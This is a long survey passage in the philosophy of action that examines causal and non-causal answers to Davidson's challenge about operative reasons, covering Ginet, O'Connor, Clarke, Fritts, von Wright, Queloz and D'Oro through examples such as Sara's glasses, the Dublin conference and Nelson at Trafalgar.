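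Stoutland also doubts that the reason for an action is always a goal. For example, he waves to a friend because she waved to him, comforts a child who has fallen off her bicycle, and swims because he enjoys it. He isn't trying to bring anything about by these actions. Speaks raises a similar problem for Wilson about actions people do for their own sake. Sehon could say that Stoutland waves in order to greet his friend. But Stoutland thinks this only describes what he is doing, and that he waves because she waved first.

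This matters to Davidson's challenge because someone can have two reasons that concern the past but only one goal. Stoutland and Sehon both discuss a man who acts on the ground that a woman has lied to him. Sehon objects that we can't yet tell from her lie what the man is trying to accomplish. Suppose that he is trying to get even with her, and that she has also insulted him, but he is acting only because of the lie. The goal of getting even would make sense given either offence. Sehon could describe the goal more fully, as getting even *for the lie*. But getting even for the lie differs from getting even for the insult only in the reason for which the man acts, which is the difference the goal was supposed to explain.

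## Ginet's non-causal account and agent causation

Carl Ginet, an American philosopher, bases his answer to Davidson's challenge on what the agent has in mind. Someone who gets even for a lie may do exactly what he would have done to get even for an insult, but he presumably has something different in mind. On Ginet's account, Alice's reason for going to the office is the e-mail if she intends this particular trip to satisfy her desire to read it, whether or not the desire causes the trip. Because of his views on free will, Ginet needs an answer that doesn't rely on causes.

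### Free actions and their reasons

Ginet is an incompatibilist. In *Reasons Explanation of Action* (1990), he defines incompatibilism as the view that any free action must be an undetermined event. An action is free, in his sense, if the agent could have done something else, or nothing, right up to the time she acted. An event is determined if the earlier state of the world and the laws of nature together settle that it will happen.

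Ginet's account of reasons is a reply to a common argument against incompatibilism.

1. People perform some free actions for reasons, and those reasons explain the actions.
2. Only a determined event can have an explanation of this kind.
3. So some free actions are determined, and incompatibilism is false.

Ginet rejects the second step. He calls his account of explanations by reasons "anomic", meaning that such explanations don't depend on laws.

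According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, the idea that a cause may only make its effect probable became popular in the twentieth century. This idea allows an incompatibilist to be a causalist. Robert Kane, for example, thinks that choosing for a reason consists partly in the reason causing the choice, though some of these choices must be undetermined. If every cause had to guarantee its effect, causalism would support the second step, and incompatibilists would need a non-causal answer to Davidson.

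Ginet doesn't accept this compromise. He thinks that if earlier events gave Alice's decision only a certain chance of happening, whether it happened would be a matter of luck and not up to her. Other incompatibilists reply that such causes leave open the alternatives that determinism was supposed to rule out.

Agent-causal theorists think that a free decision does have a cause, the agent herself. They mean the person, who lasts through time, and not any event or state in her. Most of them deny that her reasons also cause the decision, so they too have to explain what makes the e-mail Alice's reason without saying that it caused her to go.

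Ginet's view is easy to confuse with that of agent-causal theorists, because he also says that people make their actions happen. He thinks that every action is, or begins with, a simple mental act. When someone pushes a door open, this act is a volition to exert force with their arm. (Ginet revived volitions, which Ryle had attacked.) The volition causes the arm to push, which causes the door to open, but the volition itself needs no cause. It has what Ginet calls an "actish" quality, which means that it seems to the person *as if* they are making it happen, though he doesn't think they literally cause it. In a passage quoted by Information Philosopher, he writes that he makes his free mental acts occur "not by causing them, but simply by being their subject".

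Ginet admits that someone could produce an event with this quality by stimulating a person's brain, even if she had no relevant desire or intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such an event would hardly be an exercise of her agency. This is a serious problem for his account of what an action is, but his separate account of acting for a reason could be true even if some other feature makes an event an action.

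### The glasses in the bedroom

In Ginet's own case of two reasons, as the encyclopedia adapts it, a woman has left her glasses in a room where her friend is asleep. We can call them Sara and Tom. Sara wants her glasses. She also wants to wake Tom because she would like his company, though she partly wants not to because she knows he needs his sleep. She goes in, believing that this will help satisfy both her desire for the glasses and her desire to wake him. Suppose she goes in only for the glasses.

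According to Ginet, it is true that Sara went in to satisfy her desire for the glasses if

- she had this desire before she went in, and
- while going in, she remembers the desire and intends *of her going in* that it satisfy the desire or help to satisfy it.

Before she went in, Sara also wanted to wake Tom, but she doesn't intend of her going in that it satisfy that desire. So waking him isn't her reason, even if she is sure she will wake him and will be glad when she does. People often expect and welcome results they don't intend. For example, someone who takes the stairs because the lift is broken may be pleased to get some exercise. If Tom sleeps through Sara's visit and she leaves with her glasses, she has done everything she went in to do. If she had intended to wake him, she would still have something left to do.

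The intention has to be about this particular act because a more general intention could accompany an action done for a different reason. Suppose Sara plans to go into the room for her glasses sometime this evening. She goes in now to wake Tom, meaning to come back for the glasses when the light is on. As she goes in, she wants the glasses and intends to satisfy that desire by going into that room, but she isn't going in for them *this time*. Ginet's condition gives the right result, since she doesn't intend this visit to get her the glasses. Wilson relied on an intention about a particular act for a similar purpose.

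Neither of Ginet's conditions mentions a cause. Capraru thinks they meet Davidson's challenge rather easily, without the irreducible purposes that Wilson and Sehon assume. Causalists also believe that people have desires and intentions, so Ginet seems to need nothing that his opponents don't already accept.

### An intention without influence

Causalists such as Mele deny that Ginet's conditions are enough. Suppose that Sara meets both of them, but her desire for the glasses doesn't help cause her visit. Her desire to wake Tom does, and she is fully aware of that desire as she goes in. Mele would say that she isn't acting on her desire for the glasses and that it doesn't explain why she went in. Ginet still thinks that if Sara intends this visit to satisfy her desire for the glasses, it follows that she is going in to satisfy it, and no causal connection is needed.

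The case is hard to judge without knowing what Sara does next. Suppose she goes straight to the bedside table, feels for her glasses and creeps out. Then she surely went in to get them, even if the thought of Tom's company got her out of her chair. But in this version, Sara's concern with her glasses does influence her, because it leads her to the table.

Now suppose that the intention has no influence on her. She walks past the table, sits down heavily on the bed, and would have done the same if she had already been wearing her glasses. If she insists that she intends this visit as a way to get her glasses, she seems to be making an excuse, perhaps even to herself. This version supports Mele, because it suggests that an intention that makes no difference to what someone does can't make a reason operative, or perhaps isn't a real intention.

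Some non-causalists also think that Ginet requires too little. Hugh McCann, who shares Ginet's view that free actions need no causes, points out that someone might have an intention of this kind and fail to carry it out. So Sara must have the intention while she acts, and her going in must also carry it out.

Ginet could accept that the intention must guide Sara's behaviour. It might guide her steps towards the table, while her initial act of will remained uncaused. He would still disagree with Davidson's 1963 theory, but he would be much closer to the later causalists who appeal to guidance.

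Ginet may find it hard to avoid this move. Sara *hopes* that this very visit will wake Tom but, as on Wilson's account, only what she *intends* of it can be her reason. People adjust their behaviour to carry out their intentions, but they needn't do so to fulfil their hopes. If Ginet relies on this difference, the content of Sara's intention can determine which reason she acts for only because the intention affects what she does.

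### How the intention arises

Ginet's condition about intending requires Sara to have an attitude towards one of her own desires. But she could surely act on her desire for the glasses if she intended only to fetch them, without thinking about her desire. Ginet claims only that his conditions are sufficient, so this case is not a counterexample, but it limits how many actions they explain. A three-year-old who goes to the kitchen for a biscuit probably isn't thinking about what she desires. A natural repair is to make the intention about the object of the desire, so that Sara intends, of her going in, that it get her the glasses.

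A harder problem is that people also form intentions for reasons. As Sara stands outside the door, she has two desires and forms an intention to satisfy one of them. What makes her desire for the glasses her reason for forming that intention? If the answer is that she had another intention, about forming this one, we can ask the same question about that one, and so on without end.

McCann avoids this regress with an account of decisions. He thinks that to decide is to form an intention, and that forming an intention is intentional by its nature. Sara decides to go in because of the glasses if she is aware of that reason and forms an intention to go in *for the sake of getting her glasses*. The purpose is part of what she decides, so she doesn't need another intention to give her decision a purpose. Ginet gave a similar account of decisions in 2008.

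This account doesn't explain why Sara decided to go in for the glasses and not for Tom's company. But Davidson's challenge was only to say what makes the glasses her reason. An incompatibilist also expects that nothing guaranteed which of the two she would choose.

Mele raised a more serious difficulty in 2003. People sometimes make a decision for many reasons, and it is implausible that every one of them is part of what they decide. Someone who accepts a job after a month's thought may do so because of the salary, the short commute, her future colleagues and half a dozen other things. McCann could say that she simply decides to take it for the reasons she has been considering. But she may also have considered the view from the office and found that it didn't matter to her. The obvious way to distinguish the salary from the view is to say that only the salary influenced her decision.

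Randolph Clarke, one of Ginet's most persistent critics, argued in *Because She Wanted To* (2010) that Ginet's 2008 defence of his account "fails to come to grips with the chief problems". Ginet defended the account again in 2016. Cases like Sara's are unlikely to settle their dispute, since a causalist who is told that her desire played no part in causing her decision will deny that the desire was her reason, whatever the decision was about. But the example of the job doesn't depend on that disagreement. Ginet and McCann also need to distinguish the reasons for which she took the job from the other things she considered, and the content of her decision may not be detailed enough to do this.

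### O'Connor's agent as cause

Timothy O'Connor defends agent causation in *Persons and Causes* (2000). According to Buckareff's *Timothy O'Connor, Persons & Causes*, O'Connor thinks that views like Ginet's don't explain how agents control what they do, because on those views the most important mental events have no causes. He adds that if basic physical processes are causally connected, even by chance, uncaused mental events can't be part of a materialist account of the mind.

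O'Connor holds that the agent is a cause where Ginet posits none. Turning a car's ignition key triggers a mechanism, and the effect depends on the properties of the car and its circumstances. A person's properties can give her a different kind of power, the power to cause any of a range of intentions, and she herself exercises it. On O'Connor's view, Alice's decision to go to the office *is* her causing herself to have an intention to go. The intention then triggers her action and keeps it going.

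O'Connor holds that a desire explains a free decision to do something if

- before deciding, the agent had the desire and believed that doing the thing would satisfy it or help to satisfy it, and
- the agent causes her intention to do it, and this is an intention to do it here and now *in order to satisfy that desire*.

Suppose that, as Alice puts on her coat, nothing has yet settled whether she will go to the office for the e-mail or to see her assistant. She has both desires beforehand, and whichever way she decides, she causes an intention to go in order to satisfy one of them. Since she is the cause in either case, her causing the intention can't be what makes one desire rather than the other her reason. On O'Connor's account, the content of the intention makes that desire her reason.

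Buckareff notes that O'Connor relies heavily on Ginet here. The desire is present when Alice acts, but it matters only through its content and doesn't cause anything. So O'Connor disagrees with Davidson about what makes a reason operative because of the view he shares with Ginet. He introduces agent causation for a different purpose, to explain how Alice controls what she does.

O'Connor has one advantage over Ginet. He says the intention triggers and sustains the action, so he avoids the problem of an intention that merely accompanies what someone does. But Mele's objection applies again at an earlier stage, because the desire plays no part in producing the intention. If Alice's wish to read her e-mail has no influence on which intention she causes, a causalist will doubt that it explains her decision.

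The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this doubt with an analogy. When lightning starts a brush fire after a drought, the dryness of the brush explains why the lightning caused a fire. The dryness could hardly explain this without helping to cause the fire, and the explanation doesn't depend on any special feature of the fire. But according to O'Connor, Alice's desire can explain why she caused an intention even if the desire itself caused nothing, provided the intention has the right content. Other explanations of why one thing caused another don't seem to work like this.

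O'Connor can reply that lightning has no purposes, so an explanation by purpose may well work differently from an explanation by drought. But this reply relies on the phrase "in order to" in the intention he describes. In Ginet's original condition, which does not use the phrase, Sara intends that her going in *satisfy* her desire, and we can understand that without already knowing what it is to act for a purpose.

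### Actions that are not free

O'Connor and Ginet are mainly concerned with free actions, but people also act for reasons when they aren't free in the incompatibilist's sense. Suppose Alice checks her e-mail so compulsively that she could not have stayed away from the office this morning. She still goes in order to read her e-mail, not to see her assistant.

O'Connor thinks that some actions result from events rather than agent causation. Buckareff argues that this makes it especially hard for him to explain why reasons don't help cause free actions. Richard Taylor, an earlier agent-causal theorist, held that agents cause all their actions, and Buckareff suggests that this simpler theory may be preferable in that respect. Capraru points out that Ginet, too, rejects causalism only for free actions. In 2008 Ginet was willing to consider that causation might be what makes a reason operative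 when an action isn't free.

If Ginet took up that suggestion, acting for a reason would consist in one thing when Alice is free and in another when she isn't. This is possible but surprising, because her assistant can find out that she came for the e-mail without knowing whether she could have stayed at home, and he seems to learn the same kind of fact either way. Ginet's conditions don't mention freedom, so he could avoid the division by applying them to unfree actions too. But then he would have to argue for them from cases like Sara's rather than from the nature of free will.

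### Clarke's two causes

Clarke agrees with O'Connor that agents cause their free actions, but thinks that the agents' reasons must also cause those actions. In *An Integrated Agent‐Causal Account* (2003), he argues that O'Connor's view can't account for how reasons explain free actions, because it doesn't require the agent's having those reasons to cause anything. According to a review of *Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, the book that contains this chapter, Clarke holds that a free action has a joint cause. One part is the agent, the other includes her having certain reasons, and both are necessary.

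The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view with Leo, who is deciding whether to tell the truth or lie. He sees reasons for each and intends to make up his mind now. His seeing the reasons for telling the truth has some chance of causing him to decide to tell it, and his seeing the reasons for lying has some chance of causing him to decide to lie, so both decisions are open to him. But it is a law of nature that, in these circumstances, his seeing the reasons will cause a decision only if Leo himself also causes it. Leo decides to tell the truth, and his decision is caused both by him and by his seeing the reasons for telling it.

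Philosophers dispute whether the two kinds of causation can be combined in this way and whether the combination would give Leo the freedom that incompatibilists want. But if they can be combined, Clarke has a clear answer to Davidson's challenge, which is Davidson's own answer with the agent added as a further cause. Suppose that Alice freely decides to go to the office for the e-mail. Alice and her having the e-mail reason both cause the decision, but her having a reason to see her assistant does not. Alice would also have been a cause if she had decided to go to see him, so the difference lies in which reason was a cause.

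Clarke therefore avoids the brush fire objection, since on his view reasons contribute to a decision much as dryness contributes to a fire. But he inherits Davidson's problem of deviant causal chains. If the cheering thought of seeing her assistant helped to cause Alice's decision to go for the e-mail, Clarke would have to explain why that wasn't the right kind of causing, and adding that Alice also caused the decision wouldn't help.

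Clarke's earlier *An Agent-Causal View of Free Will* seems to give the agent a larger part, describing a view on which agents cause "the orderings of reasons for which they act". On this view, Alice might herself cause the e-mail to come before her assistant among her reasons for the trip. But we would still need to know what it is for the e-mail to come first. The view needs Davidson's answer if this means that her desire to read her e-mail is what moves her to go, and Ginet's if it means that she intends this trip to satisfy that desire.

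## Explaining an action by a larger action or by the best interpretation

Davidson, Sehon and Ginet all look for the selecting relation in something about Alice as she decides or acts, such as a cause, a goal or the content of an intention. Michael Thompson and his followers instead explain her trip by something larger that she is doing, of which the trip is a part. Georg Henrik von Wright and several followers of Wittgenstein hold that her reason is the one that makes the best sense of the trip, given everything else about her.

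### Cracking eggs because one is making omelettes

If you ask a cook why she is cracking eggs, she may answer "because I'm making omelettes". She explains one action by another she is in the middle of, without mentioning what she wants. Speaks (2009), in *Naive and sophisticated action theories*, sets out Thompson's distinction between naive explanations, like this one, and sophisticated ones, such as "because I want to make omelettes".

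In *Life and Action* (2008), Thompson argued that the naive answer is more basic than the sophisticated one, not shorthand for it. He accepted that people often explain actions by what they want, but thought that these explanations depend on naive ones and are variants of them. On this view, a cook who says that she *wants* to make omelettes is still explaining why she is cracking eggs by its place in making omelettes. She can be making them even if she drops the pan and nobody eats one, just as the man with the carbon paper can be making ten copies before there are ten.

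Part of Thompson's argument is that we can imagine rational beings who explain one another's actions only in the naive way. In *Some objections to naive action theory*, Speaks (2009) asks whether we can't equally imagine beings who give only sophisticated explanations. If we can, the thought experiment doesn't show which kind of explanation is more basic. But naive explanations could answer Davidson's challenge without being more basic, provided that they distinguish the operative reason and aren't implicitly causal.

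In *Reasons* (2012), Eric Wiland built a general account of reasons on Thompson's idea. Someone reading a book may say she is doing it "because I'm learning about reasons", and for Wiland this larger activity *is* her reason for reading. Anscombe's man at the pump has reasons of the same kind at each step. Wiland thought the larger action explains the smaller one by putting it in context.

*Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations* by Fritts accepts Wiland's view of what reasons are but not his view of how they explain. We can make sense of an action by putting it in a false context. If Alice's assistant wrongly thinks she has come in to train him, her visit will still make perfect sense to him.

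Some philosophers doubt that a reason has to be true to explain an action. In Jonathan Dancy's view, "Mary jumped out of bed because there was a spider in her sheets" can explain what Mary did even if there was no spider. Constantine Sandis replied that this explanation still relies on the truth that Mary believed there was a spider. Fritts adds that without a requirement of truth, Davidson's challenge would not be a challenge. Several stories can make sense of Alice's trip, and Davidson asked what makes one of them true.

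### An action as the conclusion of an argument

Fritts starts from Aristotle's idea of a practical syllogism, a piece of reasoning about what to do. In one example, the premises are that sweet foods are to be eaten and that this food is sweet. Philosophers disagree about the conclusion. It could be the judgement "I should eat this", the intention to eat it, or the eating itself. Fritts takes it to be the eating, and she also makes the first premise an action. For the cook, this gives:

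1. She is making omelettes for dinner.
2. Cracking eggs is part of making omelettes.
3. She cracks the eggs.

The first and last lines are things she does, not thoughts about doing them, and the second is a fact about means and ends.

Fritts then argues that the syllogism is a structure. A structure has places, objects that fill them, and relations that limit what can fill them. For example, the vice-presidency of the United States is a place, and whoever holds the office fills it. In the syllogism, only something that is part of making omelettes can fill the last place, so it would make no sense for the cook to crack far more eggs than her omelettes need.

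If the syllogism is a structure, it can provide what philosophers of science call a structural explanation. The shapes of a square peg and a round hole explain why the peg won't go in, whatever path it takes towards the hole. Philippe Huneman describes two ice-cream sellers who end up side by side in the middle of a beach. We can explain their positions by the fact that neither could gain customers by moving away alone, without tracing how each got there. They may have got there because each kept moving to where he could sell more, and Fritts doesn't deny that such causes exist. She holds that something can have both a causal history and a non-causal explanation, and that the non-causal explanation may better answer the question we are asking.

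She now has the materials for an answer to Davidson. A desire alone is not a reason on her account, since someone who is trying to gain weight may want to skip dinner without treating this as a reason to skip it. Instead, an activity is a candidate reason for an action if

- the agent is engaged in the activity, and
- she believes that the action is a means she can take towards it now.

Suppose a woman is making omelettes for dinner, planning an Easter egg hunt and writing a philosophy paper that will need an experiment with eggs. She believes that buying eggs would further all three activities, so she has three candidate reasons. Her operative reason is the activity that the purchase is actually part of. If she is buying the eggs only for dinner, the purchase is part of making omelettes and not of writing her paper.

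Alice's wish to see her assistant isn't yet an activity, so on this definition it may not be a candidate reason. But the problem returns if she is spending the week catching up on her e-mail and training her assistant, and going to the office would further both. Fritts would say that the trip is part of catching up on her e-mail and not part of training him.

### What makes the trip part of one activity

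A causalist will ask what makes this true. Fritts answers that an agent gives her activity a certain form, which can differ from its result. Anaya is building a house, but she does it so badly that she ends up with a large wooden crate. While she is working, she is building a house, not a crate.

This is close to Sehon's claim that Alice directs her behaviour at a goal, but Sehon treats facts about goals as basic, which Fritts wants to avoid. On her account, the truth of the explanation depends on what the agent would do and say in other circumstances. If the shopper's partner phoned to say he no longer wanted omelettes, she might put the eggs back. If someone asked about her experiment, she might say she really should get round to it this year. If embarrassment would stop her from answering honestly, we can consider what she would say if she weren't embarrassed.

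Sarah Paul objected in a 2013 talk that such facts may imply that someone acted for a reason without being what *makes* it so. Something has to explain why the shopper would put the eggs back rather than do something else, and Paul thought that causal processes do. Fritts replies that we can say what makes a statement about what would happen in other circumstances true without mentioning causes. On Robert Stalnaker's account, "if he phoned, she would put the eggs back" is true if she puts them back in the possible world most like ours in which he phones. Philosophers disagree about what makes one world more like ours, but neither Stalnaker nor David Lewis based the answer on causal laws.

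This reply defends the use of such statements in general, but Paul's question is about the shopper. Something about her as she stands at the counter makes it true that she would put the eggs back if her partner phoned. If it is a plan or intention that controls what she does, Fritts is relying on the theories she hoped to replace. If it is nothing further, Fritts's account rests on a basic fact after all, though one about many possible situations instead of one goal. The syllogism also explains less than it seemed to, because each of the shopper's three activities fits into one, and we need the facts about other circumstances to choose between them. We may even choose wrongly if she would have bought the eggs anyway for another reason, a difficulty that Fritts tries to answer.

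Speaks uses an example to show why one such fact could never be enough. A man trips on a rug and breaks his nose. He wouldn't have broken it if he hadn't tripped, but tripping isn't his reason for breaking it. Fritts can exclude this case by appealing to the man's beliefs, since he doesn't believe that breaking his nose is a means to tripping. But Speaks doubts that a theory that starts from actions can explain why acting for a reason always involves certain kinds of belief, such as the belief that one is doing the thing in question.

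Capraru asks a different question about naive explanations. He wants to know why the parts of an activity fit together so well, so that people who are making omelettes, for example, reliably get hold of eggs. The whole activity can't cause its own parts, since some of it lies in the future. He treats the naive view as a rejection of basic causalism, the claim that operative reasons cause actions. But Fritts grants that what people want and believe influences what they do, so she could answer that these influences bring the parts together and that the activity explains them in another way. Her account would then compete only with essential causalism, the claim that causing the action is what makes a reason operative.

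Citing a larger action also works no better than citing a goal, as Sehon does, when the reason concerns the past. A man who gets even with a woman for her lie, and not for her insult, would be getting even in either case, so citing that larger action doesn't distinguish the two reasons.

### Von Wright's later view

Von Wright, a Finnish philosopher, also began with the practical syllogism. In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), he considered a man who intends to ring a bell and thinks he has to press a button to do it. Once we accept that he has this intention and belief, we must describe what he does as ringing the bell to be consistent. But every candidate reason is connected with the action in this way. Von Wright noticed the problem of choosing between them and expressly set it aside.

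As Kietzmann recounts, he returned to it from the mid-1970s. By then he thought that many actions, perhaps most, are responses to what he called challenges, such as orders, questions, rules and traffic lights. A driver stops because the light has turned red, and we needn't look for a goal he hopes to achieve by stopping. This allows for people who act on something that has already happened, as Stoutland does when he waves back to his friend.

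Von Wright answered the question of which reason is operative by saying, "Efficacious reasons are precisely those in whose light we understand the action." He meant that no independent fact, such as a causal connection, makes a good interpretation correct. For him, the final test is whether the agent and the people interpreting her can agree. Normally they can, because she knows why she acted and they have no reason to doubt her answer. If her answer doesn't fit her character and the rest of her life, they may reasonably prefer another.

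Suppose Adrian thought he was giving Betty money to help her, but friends persuade him that he really wanted to look generous. Von Wright would call this a conversion. Adrian creates a new connection by arranging facts he already knew into a different picture, rather than discovering a connection that existed all along. The new picture is "more true" only in the sense that it fits more of the facts about his life and character.

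Adrian's reason does not seem to depend on such a conversation, since he gave the money last week and his friends might never have raised the subject. Kietzmann admits that in cases of self-deception the parties may never agree. If agreement made a reason operative, Adrian would then have had no operative reason. Von Wright would do better to drop the demand for agreement and say that vanity was Adrian's reason from the start because it best fits his conduct, whether or not he ever admits it.

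A causalist will still insist that a good interpretation needs some fact to make it true. Kietzmann answers on von Wright's behalf that an action and the accompanying bodily movement may be separate events, so the causes of the movement needn't explain the action. Asking for someone's reasons also differs from asking what moved her muscles. And we can't look in Alice's brain for the causes of her going to read her e-mail until we have identified that as what she is doing.

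The last point is about the order in which we find things out. Doctors had to recognise cholera by its symptoms before they could look for the bacterium, but the bacterium is still what makes a case of diarrhoea a case of cholera. There is also Erasmus Mayr's objection, reported by Capraru, that separating actions from movements leaves a mysterious parallel between the two, since whenever Alice walks to the office on purpose, her legs happen to move in the right way.

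### A push into the river

Queloz answers Davidson using a choice between two interpretations that Wittgenstein discussed in a lecture. Wittgenstein imagines walking along a river with a student called Taylor, who suddenly stretches out his arm and pushes him in. Taylor says he was pointing at something, but someone else suggests that Taylor subconsciously hates Wittgenstein.

We would believe Taylor if he was known to be truthful, had never shown unfriendly feelings, and had a church steeple in view. Other evidence could support the suggestion that he felt hatred. For example, Wittgenstein imagined finding that people who pushed someone into a river while pointing at something often pushed a person who resembled their father.

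Queloz distinguishes two answers to Davidson in Wittgenstein's remarks, using labels from Glock. According to deliberationism, the operative reason is the one that weighed most with the agent in deliberation. According to patternalism, it is the one that makes best sense of the whole pattern of what she says and does. Queloz combines them. Because people often act without deliberating, he takes the weight of a reason to depend on what the agent treats as a reason in practice and what she would say if asked, rather than on a past episode of thought.

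Alice's own statement of her reason has a special place in the pattern. If she says that she turned out the light because she wanted to sleep, then on Wittgenstein's view she *makes* a connection between what she did and why she did it. She normally isn't reporting the result of an investigation. Others can reject what she says only on the grounds that it conflicts with the rest of her behaviour.

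William Child objects that the difference between two things may consist in their causes even if we tell them apart by other features. Birdwatchers can tell a garden warbler's song from a blackcap's by its pitch and how sustained it is, but it is a garden warbler's song because a garden warbler produced it. Queloz replies that this shows only that operative reasons *could* differ from other reasons in their causal history, whereas Davidson needs to show that they must.

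This is a fair reply to Davidson, but Queloz has not shown that fitting the pattern makes a reason operative. The fit may be only a sign of the operative reason, as pitch is a sign of the bird.

Wittgenstein also held that two explanations of an action may both be correct even if they seem to conflict, as when one cites love and the other hatred. Queloz concludes that the demand for a single effective reason is an invention of theorists. But causalists don't have to demand one, since two desires can both help to cause an action. And the fact that Alice could go for both reasons doesn't explain what makes it true, on the morning in question, that she goes for only one.

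### The conference in Dublin

Julia Tanney and Giuseppina D'Oro have revived Wittgenstein's approach. Tanney, in a passage quoted by Capraru, says that giving a reason enables a puzzled person "to see the action in a new, sense-making light". D'Oro (2019), in *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist*, develops the idea with an example from her own life. She accepted an invitation to a conference in Dublin on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is. She cares deeply about the subject, and she had also always wanted to visit Dublin. When she came home, her partner Mark, who had been left with the school run, asked whether she had had a nice holiday.

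Davidson would say that Mark wonders which reason caused her to go. In D'Oro's view, he wonders which reason makes most sense of her going, given all he knows about her. D'Oro thinks that once he has settled this, he has found her real reason, and causation adds nothing to the explanation. For D'Oro, a reason explains an action by showing that it was the rational thing to do given what the agent wants and believes, whether the agent uses the reason beforehand to decide or someone else uses it afterwards to understand the agent. The action need not be morally right, and the agent's beliefs need not be true.

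D'Oro gives an example of such an inquiry. Maria cycles to work, which would help her lose weight and protect the environment. If she belongs to the Green Party, recycles diligently and switches everything off at night, protecting the environment is probably her reason. If she also wants to lose weight, we can ask whether she would still cycle if she were naturally thin. Similarly, Mark can ask whether D'Oro would have accepted an invitation to Reading.

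These are good ways of finding out someone's reason, and causalists use them too. D'Oro's distinctive claim is that a reason is the operative one because it makes the most sense of the action, not because it caused the action.

### Davidson's own interpreter

Kietzmann argues that Davidson is in no position to object, because his own theory of interpretation doesn't use the claim that reasons are causes. Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a stranger without knowing her language, beliefs or desires. We can't work out any of these separately, because what a person means by a sentence depends on what she believes, and what she does depends on her beliefs and desires together.

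Davidson's imaginary interpreter therefore starts by observing which sentences the stranger would prefer to be true. He then assigns meanings, beliefs and desires together, using a theory of truth for her language and a mathematical theory of rational choice. Many assignments would fit what he observes, so he follows the principle of charity and assumes that she is largely rational and largely right about the world. He looks for the assignment that makes the best overall sense of her.

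Davidson never checks whether a desire caused an action. Kietzmann quotes Geert Keil's complaint that Davidson chooses the reason that gives the most plausible explanation and then "just calls it the cause". He adds the causal claim only afterwards, because he has already decided on philosophical grounds that operative reasons are causes.

Kietzmann seems right that this theory gives no support to causalism, but it doesn't follow that causalism is false or idle, since the way we identify a reason may differ from what makes it operative. The theory may even help Davidson. His interpreter can conclude that Alice wants to read her e-mail, that she wants to see her assistant, and that she wants the second more. But he can't yet tell from this which desire she is acting on this morning. If he follows the rule that Keil finds in Davidson, "best reason = strongest cause", he will get it wrong whenever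 she acts on the weaker desire. Davidson could say that an account of acting for a reason therefore needs more than a good interpretation of the agent's attitudes.

### Whether people come out too rational

Capraru objects that if the operative reason is the one that makes most sense of an action, then people always act for the best reasons. The account would then hardly allow for procrastination or drinking too much, which people do for short-sighted reasons despite better reasons not to.

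This objection confuses reasons for an action with reasons against it. Suppose a man has another drink although he knows that he has to drive home. His need to drive is a better reason than his thirst, but it is a reason *not* to drink, so his thirst makes sense of his drinking and his need to drive does not. D'Oro can say that he drank because he was thirsty and that he was foolish to do it.

Someone who has two reasons for the same action and acts on the worse one is a harder case. A man visits his grandmother in hospital. He loves her, and he also hopes she will leave him her house. Love would make the visit more reasonable, and he may have been affectionate all his life, but this afternoon he visits in order to get the house. Queloz says the operative reason is the one that "trumps other reasons" in the agent's own view. But the grandson may think love is by far the better reason and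 be ashamed of the other.

A defender of interpretation can appeal to more detail. Perhaps the grandson cancelled his visit last week when he heard that the will was already signed, and today he brings a lawyer's card. The house then makes better sense of these facts, although love would be a better reason for visiting. This reply saves the view by taking "makes most sense" to mean "best explains all the evidence" rather than "shows the action in the most reasonable light". But a causalist also thinks we should accept the reason that best explains the evidence. D'Oro differed from the causalist in holding that a reason explains by justifying, and this reply gives up that idea.

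### When interpreters disagree

People with different information or different views of human nature can reasonably interpret the same action differently. Capraru worries that someone's reason would then depend on whom we ask. This matters for blame, because courts and friends treat a person who acted from greed differently from one who acted from need. It would be unjust to condemn someone based on an interpretation that is correct only for some observers.

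Defenders can avoid this by appealing to the interpretation that would best fit *all* the facts, not only those that one observer has. Mark and his neighbour may disagree about why D'Oro went to Dublin, but at least one of them would change his mind if he knew more. The problem would remain only where two interpretations fit all the facts equally well.

D'Oro accepts that there may be no determinate answer in such cases. She notes that utilitarians don't give up utilitarianism just because they can't choose between two actions that would produce equal happiness. She also says that if two tennis players are level, we can't ask them to settle the match by playing football. She thinks causalists do something similar when they bring in causes to break a tie between reasons.

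The comparison with utilitarianism isn't quite fair to the causalist. When two actions would produce equal happiness, utilitarians don't think one of them is better in some hidden way. But when the evidence about Alice is evenly balanced, most people still think she went for the e-mail, for her assistant, or for both. D'Oro points out that someone can act on two reasons at once, but if Alice does, "both" is a definite answer, and evenly balanced evidence doesn't show that it is correct.

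### Nelson and Sherlock Holmes

In a 2013 reply to D'Oro's earlier work, Alfred Mele said that causalists want to know what makes it true that someone acted for a particular reason, even if nobody can ever find out that she did, and aren't worried about how to find out her reason. As D'Oro reports his criticism, an account that leaves out what actually goes on in people's minds treats them like characters in novels.

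The causalist in D'Oro's dialogue illustrates this with Admiral Nelson, who went on deck at Trafalgar in full uniform, where a marksman shot him. Some historians think that he wanted a glorious death, others that he couldn't face a scandal at home or was reckless. Suppose instead that his memory had briefly failed, that he believed he was walking in a park, and that he told nobody. No historian could ever have grounds to believe this, but it could still be true. A similar claim about Sherlock Holmes couldn't be true unless Conan Doyle had given readers some reason to believe it.

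D'Oro agrees that real people have thoughts that fictional people lack, but she argues that these thoughts are irrelevant to why someone acted, because reasons present an action as the thing to do and don't describe what passed through anyone's mind. She adds that we sometimes reject a person's account of her reasons even when we believe it matches what she consciously thought. For example, Mark might accept that D'Oro thought only about metaphilosophy as she replied to the invitation, and still suspect that she would have found the theme less compelling in a duller city.

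This shows that conscious thoughts don't settle the matter, but causalists never said they did. They can agree with Mark and say her wish to see Dublin influenced her without her noticing. Capraru also answers the point about description. If someone wants tiramisu and believes a certain shop sells it, it makes sense for her to go there. Descriptive facts about what she wants and believes determine what it makes sense for her to do. So facts about Nelson's mind can be relevant to his reason, even though reasons also justify.

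D'Oro would do better to let the interpreter consider everything about Nelson, including his lapse of memory. The best interpretation would then be that he was going for a stroll. She would have to give up her claim that such facts are irrelevant, but she wouldn't have to become a causalist. The lapse changes which candidate reasons Nelson *has*, since a man who thinks he is in a park has no thought of dying in battle. To support Davidson, we need a Nelson who remembers where he is and wants both glory and an escape from scandal. The story of the lost memory doesn't show that there would still be a fact about which of these was his reason for going on deck, though many people will feel that there would be.

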